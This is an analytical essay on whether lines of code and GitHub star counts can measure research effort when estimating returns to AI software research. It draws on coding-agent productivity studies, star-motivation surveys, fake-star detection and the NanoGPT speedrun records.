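The model gives rises of 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The observed rises were 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. If G grows without limit in the first step, G^(−3) goes to zero, and releases still rise by only about 9%. In this model, tripling their code had already given autocomplete users nearly all the extra releases that more code alone could bring.

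Applying the value of 0.25 to agents would require further evidence. When Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete parameters to predict the effects of interactive agents, their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. They think this is because agents also help with the later stages. They assumed that σ and θ are the same at every stage, and they treat the result as suggestive evidence that the inputs depend on each other, not as a measurement of how software production works.

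Wordier code could explain part of the pattern without any bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues accept that it may inflate counts of lines and files, but point out that it can't inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases. They also argue that autocomplete doesn't have this problem, because developers accept or reject each suggestion. That argument is weaker, since a developer may accept a suggestion that works even if it is longer than necessary. Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would account for only part of the 8.4-fold increase in lines with interactive agents. Dividing by it leaves a 4.6-fold increase, still far more than the rise in pull requests or releases.

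Releases also measure output imperfectly, because they range from a small correction to a year's work. If developers put more into each release, the count understates what they delivered. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people used the additional software. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be worse, or users may be unable to find the good ones among so many, and the data fit both explanations.

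The figures have also changed as the study has grown. In the May version, the combined effect of all three classes of tool was 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that a later version, which covers more than 500,000 developers, puts these increases at 240%, 80% and 30%. The measured gap between activity and output has therefore widened.

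### What companies completed

Public GitHub projects include many hobby and side projects. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied paid work instead, using records from Jellyfish on 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. Companies adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes at companies that had not yet adopted them.

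After adoption, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting the tasks and larger features that teams marked as completed in tracking systems such as Jira. Completions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. According to Pipeline Mag, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% over the average before adoption.

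That limit allows for a modest rise in output. Lines of code rose by 30%, so if completed work had risen by the full 12%, it would have grown about 43% as much as lines, measured in logarithms. The same ratio for releases in the GitHub data was only 9%. At that ratio, 30% more lines would have brought about 2% more completed work, which Chen and Stratton would have had difficulty distinguishing from zero. Their result is consistent with the GitHub study, but it doesn't show that the extra code was worthless.

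Counting completed tasks could mislead if teams had started to include more work in each task. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which reproduces much of an Ars Technica report on the study.

The 30% rise in lines describes whole companies, where some employees may hardly use the agents, while the 741% rise on GitHub describes individual adopters. The GitHub average also gives a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time programmer. The 30% is therefore a better starting point for estimating how much AI inflates a company's total line count, though the data end in March 2026 and newer agents may have a larger effect.

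Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. The average time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49% (from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*). Reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, and left 35% more comments on each. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. Reviewing takes time but adds few lines, so line counts leave out much of this work.

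The longer delay doesn't translate directly into hours of work, because a pull request may spend most of that time waiting. One junior engineer told the researchers that a single senior colleague had to approve all changes on their project and could look at the junior engineer's work only about once a week.

Pipeline Mag argues that reviewers send more work back because the agents' drafts are worse. The average pull request did not get longer, so length can't explain the extra corrections. But the same junior engineer described new rules that required senior approval for AI-generated code after it had caused outages. These rules could lead to more requests for changes even if the code were as good as before. An earlier version of the study, which covered about 500 companies, also found no significant increase in features shipped, but Jellyfish reported at the time that code quality did not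 seem to be declining.

Data from automated testing also show a gap between activity and finished work. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes an analysis by CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Across 28 million runs, activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of a team's code, fell by 7%. The 59% figure covers all teams, so some may have merged much more code while the typical team merged less.

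### Does this carry over to research code?

Research code rarely has anything like a release. A researcher may write a script, run it once, learn that an idea doesn't work and never use it again. That script could be more valuable than a thousand lines of a finished product if it saves colleagues from spending a month on the same idea, but counts of completed tasks or published versions would miss its value.

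The later stages also differ. A script for a single experiment may need little review, so the delays that Chen and Stratton found could be shorter. But the experiment also needs chips and someone to decide whether the result is real and what to try next, and extra code supplies neither. Demirer and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe creative work, with AI producing many candidate ideas and people still having to choose among them. They haven't tested this, and neither the elasticity of 0.25 nor the 9% ratio between releases and lines is an estimate for research.

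Line counts may rise faster than output in research as well. Kwa reports that people at METR, a research organization, use AI to generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand. In one example, someone redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Such work may have some value, but probably much less per line than the original analysis. Research repositories can also fill up with near-copies. If an agent creates twenty versions of a 500-line training script that differ in one setting, the repository gains 10,000 lines, while a person who put the twenty settings in a list might have added only twenty lines.

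The eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic doesn't by itself show how much more research the company does. An outsider would also need to know how many of the changes improved a model or answered a research question. Companies could count the changes that end up in their final training runs, but those changes differ greatly in value, and few outsiders could check the count.

Lines of code are easier to use as a measure when a project has a fixed goal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, training time measures output directly, so lines of code are needed only to estimate effort. They are most likely to do this well while contributors use the same language and similar tools. When contributors start using AI agents, an analyst can ask a few of them how long recent changes took and compare their answers with older ones. The analyst can then estimate how much lines per hour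 have changed and subtract that from the growth in lines.

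## What does a repository's star count measure?

Stars avoid some of the problems with lines of code, because wordy code or a change of programming language doesn't add any. The argument for using them to measure effort is that a project with more attention should have more people trying to improve it. Stars also accumulate, as hours worked do, so the total might rise in proportion to all the effort so far. Plots of the NanoGPT speedrun's progress against its stars rely on this argument.

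The argument holds only if three shares stay constant as a project grows: the share of people noticing the project who star it, the share of them who use it, and the share of users who try to improve it. These shares can be small, because a constant factor cancels out of r.

Software researchers usually measure attention to a project separately from work on it. *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026), for example, measures a project's community by its stars, contributors and forks (copies of the repository that other users make). It measures activity by commits, pull requests and issues, which are reports of problems or requests for features.

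### Why developers give stars

The main evidence on why people star repositories comes from Borges and Valente's *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018). They emailed 4,370 developers who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most popular repositories and asked why. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, 36.7% had used it or were using it, and 4.6% had followed a recommendation. Some gave more than one reason.

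So only about a third of the respondents mentioned using the project, and wanting to contribute was not among the reasons Borges and Valente list. They surveyed only the people who had most recently starred projects that were already popular. The first people to star a project may be more likely to work on it, in which case the work per star would fall as the project became more popular.

Borges and Valente also asked developers, in a single question, whether they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, and 73% said yes. About 9% of those who said yes added that they look at stars when choosing what to use but not where to contribute. One preferred to contribute to projects with fewer stars, because a smaller community is easier to approach.

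### Do stars bring in users?

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) tested whether adding stars to software brings in users, as it should if developers choose software by its stars. From 622 new Python packages, Shen and Sood picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them, then bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of those packages. Compared with the untreated packages, the median number of stars rose by 19 for treated packages without bought stars and by 69 for those with them. Over the following months, they found no detectable effect on downloads, forks, pull requests or issues, and the packages didn't attract extra stars from other people.

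The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, and 69 stars may be too few to impress anyone. One developer in the 2017 survey said they noticed only whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars. The added stars also came from people with no particular interest in the packages, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when many people who might need a project discover it.

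A project's stars are loosely related to how much it is used. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) compared stars with downloads for packages in three programming languages and found correlations of 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. About a quarter of the PHP packages and a fifth of the Ruby packages had many downloads but few stars. Koch and colleagues think many of these are small utilities that other software installs automatically, so developers may use them without visiting their pages.

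Downloads are themselves a poor measure of use, because automated testing systems download the same package repeatedly. Koch and colleagues instead looked for 58 JavaScript libraries on popular websites and found a correlation of 0.61 between a library's stars and the number of sites using it. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) had found a similar correlation, 0.68, between a project's stars and the number of programs that depend on it.

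### Does attention bring in work?

Borges and Valente compared the stars of the 5,000 most popular repositories with several indicators of the work done on them. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) did the same with an earlier sample. The table gives the rank correlations, which show how closely the ranking of projects by stars matches their ranking by another measure.

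| Stars compared with | 2016 study | 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the repository | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Commits | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Contributors | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Forks | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The correlations of stars with commits and with contributors changed a lot between the samples, so neither correlation is a stable property of stars. Both may also be too low, because the studies covered only popular projects. In the 2018 sample, half of the repositories had between 2,085 and 4,541 stars, and a correlation tends to be weaker when one of the quantities varies so little.

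The near-zero correlation with age is a bigger problem for the argument. Hours worked can only accumulate, so if stars followed cumulative effort, older projects should tend to have more stars. Some projects also have many stars but very few contributors. Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, had about 16,000 stars and one listed contributor.

Even a high correlation between stars and effort across projects would not show that the two grow at the same rate within one project, which is what an estimate of r requires. In *This Is Damn Slick!*, Fang, Lamba and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this by measuring what happens when a project suddenly gets more attention. They collected 44,544 tweets and retweets that linked to 2,370 repositories and grouped them into bursts. For each burst, they compared the repository with up to five others that had been growing in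 the same way but nobody was tweeting about at the time.

A burst of tweets raised new stars by about 7% and first-time contributors by about 2%. In logarithms, first-time contributors grew about 29% as much as new stars. If that ratio held over the long run, a tenfold rise in stars would go with only a twofold rise in contributors. An analyst who used stars to measure effort would then underestimate r by a factor of about 3.4, getting 0.44 when the true value was 1.5.

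That ratio is a rough guide at best. Fang and colleagues counted new committers in the three days after a burst, and got consistent results with a seven-day window, but someone who discovers a project on Twitter may need weeks to learn the code before committing any. Counting new committers also leaves out any extra work that existing contributors might do when a project gets attention.

Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, also studied 163 AI projects posted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and found statistically significant rises in stars, forks and contributors between the month before the post and the month after. They had no comparison group for this test, and developers often announce a project when they have just finished something new, so some of the rise could have happened without the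 post.

A project can gain contributors without gaining people who write code. *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024) found that projects gained more stars when a larger share of their contributors mainly reported issues. A good issue report can save developers hours, but writing one usually takes less time than developing a new training method.

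Counts of committers, like counts of merged lines, leave out failed attempts. A weak link between stars and accepted code therefore doesn't prove an equally weak link between stars and hours worked.

### Sudden jumps and idle projects

News coverage can bring a project thousands of stars without a matching amount of work. In 2016, a repository containing the guidance software from the 1969 Moon landing gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. Borges and Valente classified 2.3% of the projects they tracked as viral. Of the 22 developers of viral projects who answered a survey, 16 credited posts on social media, mostly Hacker News.

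Smaller jumps are common among AI tools. In *Launch-Day Diffusion*, Kraishan (2025) followed 138 repositories after they were posted on Hacker News. They gained an average of 121 stars in a day and 289 in a week, but a few very popular projects raised the average, and the typical project gained far fewer. Projects posted in the afternoon, London time, gained about 200 more stars than those posted at the worst hours, although the hour of a post has nothing to do with how much work went into the project.

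A famous founder can have a similar effect at launch. GitHub shows users what the people they follow have starred, so a well-known developer's project can collect thousands of stars before anyone else has contributed code. Even ordinary projects get a disproportionate number of stars early. The median repository in the 2018 study had received 7% of its stars in its first four weeks and 1.6% in its most recent four.

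Projects also keep gaining stars when little work is being done on them. In the slowest-growing group, which contained 58% of the projects, the typical project gained about 20% more stars in a year when the median number of commits was 19. Borges and Valente asked 100 developers from this group why growth was slow, and 14 of the 26 who answered blamed a lack of maintenance or activity. Users can remove a star but have little reason to, so an abandoned project usually keeps its total. This doesn't matter if an analyst uses the total to represent all the work to date, but it makes the total misleading as a measure of current effort.

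Star counts can also reflect changing interest in a whole field. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues found that stars and forks of AI projects rose strongly after the release of ChatGPT, while commits and contributors did not visibly change. GitHub grew from about 28 million users in 2018 to over 100 million in early 2023, which could have brought more stars for the same work. But the number of repositories that could receive those stars grew even faster, from 79 million to 420 million, so the net effect on a single project is unclear.

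AI agents can do a lot of work without adding any stars. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that rewards learning in fewer steps. The agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If research effort includes the work of AI systems, a star count leaves out nearly all of this work.

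### Suspected fake stars

Project owners can also buy stars, usually in batches of at least 50. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a detector that looks for bought stars by flagging two patterns in GitHub's public activity records.

- Low activity: an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. StarScout ignores these accounts unless the repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars.
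- Lockstep: a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the group starring each repository within 30 days.

Ordinary users sometimes match these patterns by chance, and fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. StarScout therefore applies a further filter to find repositories that probably ran a fake-star campaign. In at least one month, the repository must have received more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these must have made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fake stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository has received.

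StarScout, a tool for detecting fake stars on GitHub, flagged about 6 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024, less than 2% of the total. Filtering these results left 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns. Such campaigns became far more common in 2024. In July of that year, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had one.

He and colleagues tested the StarScout detector on a known malware campaign that had relied on fake stars, and it found 81% of the campaign's 847 repositories. They could not directly measure how many of its detections were false, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub. About 90% had, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were malicious, but weaker evidence about the legitimate-looking projects that remained online.

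AI projects made up 15% of a random sample of those surviving repositories and 32% of the 78 flagged repositories that had reached GitHub's Trending page. He et al. give no figure for AI's share of comparable repositories without fake stars, so these percentages don't show that AI developers cheat more than others.

Buying stars seems to bring little real attention. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the relationship turned slightly negative. A careless owner might both buy stars and neglect the project, so the purchase may not have caused the later decline.

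### How each distortion moves r

Extra stars can lower or raise the estimate of r, depending on when they arrive. Suppose a project's effort quadruples while its efficiency doubles, so the true r is 0.5. Without extra stars, its count would rise in proportion to effort, from 1,000 to 4,000. If news coverage adds 5,000 stars between the first and last measurements, the count rises from 1,000 to 9,000 and the estimate is 0.32. If a famous founder's followers add those 5,000 stars before the first measurement, the count rises from 6,000 to 9,000 and the estimate is 1.71, well above the threshold for accelerating progress.

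| What happens | Error | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage or bought stars add a jump during the record | One-off rise in stars per hour | Too low |
| Fame or bought stars add a block before the record starts | Fixed amount in both totals | Too high |
| Fame multiplies stars by the same factor throughout | Constant factor | Unchanged |
| Stars keep arriving after work slows | Upward drift | Too low |
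| Interest fades while people or AI agents keep working | Downward drift | Too high |
| Stars vary at random around effort | Random error | Too low |
| People star a project because it succeeds | Output mixed into the measure of effort | Closer to 1 |

The last error can occur even if every star is genuine. Borges and Valente found that half of the projects gained at least 49% more stars in the week after a major release than in other weeks, so people probably give some stars in response to results. Suppose the growth rate of stars is the average of the growth rates of efficiency and effort. Using stars to measure effort would then give an estimate of 1.33 when the true r is 2, and 0.67 when the true r is 0.5. The estimate stays on the correct side of 1, but it understates how rapid an acceleration is and how severe a slowdown is.

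An analyst can spot sudden jumps by plotting stars by date, but GitHub's history omits stars that users have since withdrawn. Shen and Sood point out that recovering those requires saving the totals daily. Early stars have had the most time to be withdrawn, so a curve reconstructed from the surviving ones may start too low. It would then overstate the growth in stars and make the estimate of r too low.

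## What did plotting the NanoGPT speedrun against code and stars show?

Thomas Kwa, in a post on the forum LessWrong, plotted the progress of the NanoGPT speedrun against both proxies, lines of code and stars. He found that the gains were shrinking and took this as evidence against a software intelligence explosion. Commenters disputed most steps in his argument, and speedrun records set since then help settle some of the disputes.

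### The contest and its records

Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) is about 3.8%. The program that reaches the target fastest holds the record. Jordan explains in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the contest's public repository, that the target matches a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026.

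Contestants can change almost anything except the text the model learns from. Because results vary from run to run, contestants have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with a p-value below 0.01. A run in January 2025 finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, but it didn't count because it divided the text into tokens differently.

The speedrun attracts forecasters because it makes software efficiency (A) easy to measure. The goal and the chips stay the same, so halving the training time doubles A. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, also values the documentation, since each record includes the model's design and training curves.

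The hardware is only nearly fixed, because two sets of eight H100s can run the same program at slightly different speeds. In METR's example, a contributor reran an 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds. The contributor's improved program took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the old record and listed the new one as 85.58 seconds. Jordan also changed the timing rules after record 21, which added about four seconds to an unchanged program's time.

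Some records involved far more work inside the project than others, as these five from Jordan's list suggest.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Cut in time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | 21% | Muon, a new method for adjusting the model during training |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | 8% | A newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | 30% | A switch to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature |
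| 18 | January 2025 | 3.4 | 5% | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 | 5% | Five changes by six contributors |

### What Kwa plotted

Kwa describes four plots, which show performance and the logarithm of performance, each against lines of code and against stars. The speedrun had about 53 improvements at the time. He concluded that a software intelligence explosion was likely only if future AI systems were exponentially faster at research than people.

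One commenter objected that Kwa was arguing against Forethought's model without making the log-log plot that the model calls for. Kwa confirmed that he had not made one.

Two of the four plots can't show whether r is above or below 1, because a curve of log performance against an unlogged count flattens for any positive r.

The meaning of the other two depends on whether one measures performance as training time or as speed. Suppose r is 2 and training takes 45 minutes after 100 hours of work. It would take 11.3 minutes after 200 hours, 5 after 300 and 2.8 after 400. The savings shrink from 34 minutes to 6 and then to 2, so progress seems to be stalling even though r is well above the threshold. If performance means speed, a curve that flattens on plain axes does point to an r below 1, provided that the proxy grows in proportion to effort.

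The real records look just as different when measured by training time and by training runs per hour. The first 20 records cut training time by 42 minutes, and the next 57 cut it by only 1.6 minutes. In runs per hour, the first 20 raised the speed from 1.3 to 20, and the next 57 raised it from 20 to 42, a slightly larger gain.

The repository had 2,272 stars in mid-February 2025, when the record was 3.00 minutes. By March 2026 the program was 2.1 times as fast. Assuming stars tracked total effort, r over that period would be above 1 only if the repository had fewer than about 4,760 stars in March 2026. A burst of publicity could easily push the count above that number.

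### Was the contest near its limit?

Another commenter suggested that the gains were shrinking because the program was already close to the fastest possible. In Forethought's model, r falls near such a limit, so a low r there would be weak evidence about fields with more room to improve. Kwa replied that two more improvements had come out in the past week, though they were smaller and took more code.

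The record has continued to fall, reaching 81.2 seconds in May 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an automated research system had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. So the program wasn't at an absolute limit when Kwa wrote, though progress can slow long before a program reaches one.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that improvements specific to one hardware setup always run out, since chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time. One of his examples is the PyTorch upgrade in record 7, which made the speedrun 9% faster. This limit matters only to the extent that progress came from using the chips better. Gundlach asked AI models to estimate how many calculations each record's program performed, and found that better use of the chips made the speedrun only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest. Nearly all the rest of the speedup came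 from needing fewer calculations.

That factor looks low, because Record 6 spread Muon's extra work across the chips and, together with the PyTorch upgrade, made the program 1.27 times as fast. Gundlach's estimate could still be right if other changes used the chips less efficiently. Jordan's figures still support Gundlach's broader point, because by early 2025 the program needed about one-fourteenth as much text as Karpathy's and was 15 times as fast. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks training could still become more efficient by several orders of magnitude, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the model.

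People have mistaken a pause in this contest for a limit before. The record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of that period, admits thinking the contest was saturated.

The pause may have had an organisational cause. According to another commenter, it began around the time OpenAI hired the contest's organiser, who then stopped reviewing submissions for a while. When nobody accepts submissions, the number of merged lines stays the same even if people keep working. The repository can still gain stars, and each one would extend a plot like Kwa's to the right without any rise in performance.

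### Did later gains take more work or only more code?

Another objection was that lines of code are a poor measure of researcher-hours. Kwa remarked that recent improvements had taken more code, but this is evidence of harder research only if the number of lines written per hour stayed roughly constant.

The improvements from the second half of 2025 give reason to doubt this. One contributor wrote special low-level code for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which saved about one second. Someone else removed a layer from the model and saved about 1.5 seconds. Changing the number of adjustable scalars in the model from 64 to 56 also saved about 1.5 seconds, though the contributor who describes this change doesn't fully understand why.

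djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students at Yale tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made the program slower or less accurate. About a third failed in their first training run. The idea that worked involved attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. An attention layer partly repeats what the model already knows about the current token, and the students found a way to remove some of this repetition. Their first version removed all of it in certain layers and just missed the target loss. They then let the model learn how much to remove and applied the change to more layers. The final submission changed about 15 lines and saved 0.6 seconds.

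If later records required more failed attempts like these, lines per hour fell over time, and Kwa's plots understated how quickly effort grew. But METR found that later records used more low-level hardware code, which can take many lines to implement one idea. That would have made the plots overstate the growth of effort. Without a record of hours, it isn't clear which effect was larger.

### Experiments were not fixed either

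Forethought's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. The speedrun fixes the chips used in the official run, but contributors can use as much computing power as they like to test ideas beforehand.

Testing also took less compute as the program got faster. A full training run used six chip-hours in May 2024 and about 0.19 in March 2026, so the same number of chip-hours allowed 31 times as many runs. The practical gain was smaller because preparing the program also took time. In early 2025, the first compilation took around five minutes, longer than the training run itself.

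Two contributors told METR that they had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. AI agents can use far more computing, as when Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours in two weeks on a separate version of the contest. If experiments grew faster than hours worked, a plot against hours alone would overstate r. Correcting for the extra experiments could therefore lower the estimated returns further, so this objection doesn't necessarily weaken Kwa's case.

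### Does a small model tell us about large ones?

One commenter expected any small part of AI training to run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa replied that the speedrun's improvements had changed almost every component of the model and its training, so he didn't consider it a small part. He thought the two main things missing from the speedrun were scale and better data.

Some of the methods work on larger models. In October 2024, Jordan used the speedrun's program to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 12 times as many as the contest's model. The larger model matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the speedrun itself was by then 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as at the start. Developers of much larger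 models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon, but Jordan expects some of the contest's other methods to fail at larger scales.

Kwa also reasoned that if the contest's early 15-fold gain were typical, larger models might allow something like a 100-fold improvement over today's algorithms. He didn't believe this, because the original NanoGPT was a 300-line program written to be easy to read, while the leading companies have already optimised their own code.

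He added that if easy improvements were plentiful, the companies would need little extra effort to get their efficiency gains of about threefold a year. By his figures, though, their computing grows fivefold a year and their research labour about threefold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of 1.0 if only labour counts as effort, and 0.81 if labour and computing count equally. A commenter who started from OpenAI's headcount and a much higher estimate of progress got an r above 1.

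### Progress can be fast without accelerating

A commenter pointed out that a software intelligence explosion doesn't require efficiency to rise faster than total effort, and that a 23.5-fold improvement, roughly what the speedrun had achieved by then, would be a major explosion if it happened quickly enough. Kwa accepted this objection almost completely, agreeing that he had been a bit sloppy, and suggested that the threshold for very fast progress might be an r of about 0.75 instead of 1.

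If r is 0.75, λ is 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency still rises 32-fold in a little over eight months and about 1,000-fold in just under three years.

The two were partly using "explosion" in different senses. Kwa meant something like six months of automated research producing larger gains than the three years from 2023 to 2025. Whether that happens depends on both r and how fast progress is when automation begins.

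### Counting records instead

Another commenter had plotted the logarithm of training time against the logarithm of the record number instead of using lines or stars. A statistical test placed the largest change in the trend at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention. The slope was −0.80 before the change and −0.53 after it, so doubling the number of records cut training time by about 43% before the change and 31% after.

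If every record took the same effort, these slopes would give an r of 0.80 and then 0.53, both below the threshold. If each record took more work than the last, so that total effort grew with the square of the record number, both values would halve. If total effort grew only with the square root, both would double, to above 1. METR's estimates suggest that effort per record has been roughly constant since early 2025, though it considers the evidence weak.

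Even if effort per record is constant, the later slope of −0.53 may be misleading, because a straight-line fit can hide a changing slope. METR finds that the average percentage gain per record has been steady since January 2025. Between records 19 and 77, the gain averages about 1.4% per record. The size of the slope on a log-log plot is roughly this gain multiplied by the record number, so it would grow from about 0.27 at record 20 to about 1.05 at record 77.

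The record count also depends on how contributors group their changes. Record 20 combined five changes that could have been separate records, while record 18 changed a single number. Only successful attempts become records, so the count partly measures research output. Using it to measure effort therefore has the same problem as using lines of code to measure both effort and output.

### Early records borrowed more

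METR sorted the 77 records by where their main idea came from. Imported ideas came directly from a paper or a software library, adapted ideas significantly changed existing work, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas made the program 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total 31-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the progress and invented ones for about 14%.

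Most of the borrowing happened early. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, counts as invented, compared with a third of the later ones. Those 20 records also account for almost four-fifths of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. Record 12 cut training time by 30%, but its contributor mainly had to move the program to FlexAttention. PyTorch's developers had done the difficult work, and none of their hours or code appear in the speedrun's repository.

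This could make the returns seem to fall sharply even if they had stayed constant. Suppose the program tripled in length and became 15 times as fast over the first 20 records. Over the next 57, it doubled in length and became 2.1 times as fast. If we measured effort in lines, r would fall from 2.5 to 1.1. But if the first 20 records drew on so much outside work that total effort rose 13-fold, r would be about 1.1 in both periods. The gains would have shrunk because contributors had used up many of the published ideas and had to do more of the research themselves.

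The later records are therefore a better guide to what would happen if AI had to produce all the new ideas, but they also depend on outside work. The Yale students adapted their idea from a paper. Even Muon, which METR counts as invented, drew on an earlier speed contest for image recognition and on a draft paper that the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Bernstein sent to Jordan. METR's categories are based on one researcher's judgement, with help from an AI model, so the exact factors are uncertain. But the classification would have to be badly wrong for early and late lines of code to rely equally on borrowed research.

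## How many hours did the NanoGPT speedrun take?

People spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun between May 2024 and April 2026, according to an estimate METR published in July 2026. That is less than a year of full-time work for one person, although 38 people contributed to the 82 records. At $150 an hour, which METR chose to match the starting salary of a junior AI researcher, the work would have cost about $250,000.

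METR wanted to compare AI agents with human contributors on cost, so it needed to know what human progress had cost. It began by interviewing two contributors about six records.

### What the contributors remembered

The two contributors had set 25 of the 82 records between them. The table shows how long they thought the six records had taken, with their own ranges in brackets.

| Record | Cut in time | Hours | Hours per 1% | Where most of the time went |
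|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 | Studying the model's behaviour to find an idea |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 | Tuning a method from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 | Tuning a one-line change |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 | Reading papers and running experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas |

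The six records took 142 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The hours needed for each 1% reduction varied more than tenfold between records, so the average depends heavily on which ones METR asked about. METR picked the six to represent different types of change, but none comes from the first 33 records or the last 24.

Finding an idea usually took much longer than carrying it out. For record 34, the contributor explored for about 20 hours, then spent three to five hours tuning. Neither contributor thought experience had made new records quicker to find, because although their tools and intuition had improved, fewer good ideas were left. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says the best way to find a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first. The contributor who wrote it worked on the speedrun in their free time and has no job in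 AI, so the $150 wage is only a rough guide to the value of an hour.

METR's total leaves out some work the contributors described. According to the interview notes, one contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about ideas and chatting with other contributors. Including those hours would raise the total by almost a third. But METR's main text describes what seems to be the same work as "several days", which is much less than 500 hours.

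The same contributor spent about 70 hours on their first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and ten minutes on their latest. Ten contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. If each of them had needed 70 hours for a first record, those ten records alone would have taken 700 hours.

### Estimating the other records from their code

For the remaining records, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, how long one experienced engineer would have needed to develop each change from the previous record. METR gave the model each record's code changes, description, discussion and timing logs. The model estimated the hours of research, implementation and experimentation separately, then added them up.

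METR warned the model in its instructions that the path to a solution looks clearer in hindsight than it was, and that a five-line change could represent weeks of work. METR also gave it example estimates of half an hour for changing one setting, about 10 hours for a method from a recent paper, and 35 hours or more for a new invention.

As a check, METR had the model estimate each step that contributors had saved while working on a record, and compared the sum with its estimate for the whole record. The correlation was 0.88, so the model's estimates are fairly consistent, but they could still be systematically wrong if the code doesn't reveal how much work went into it.

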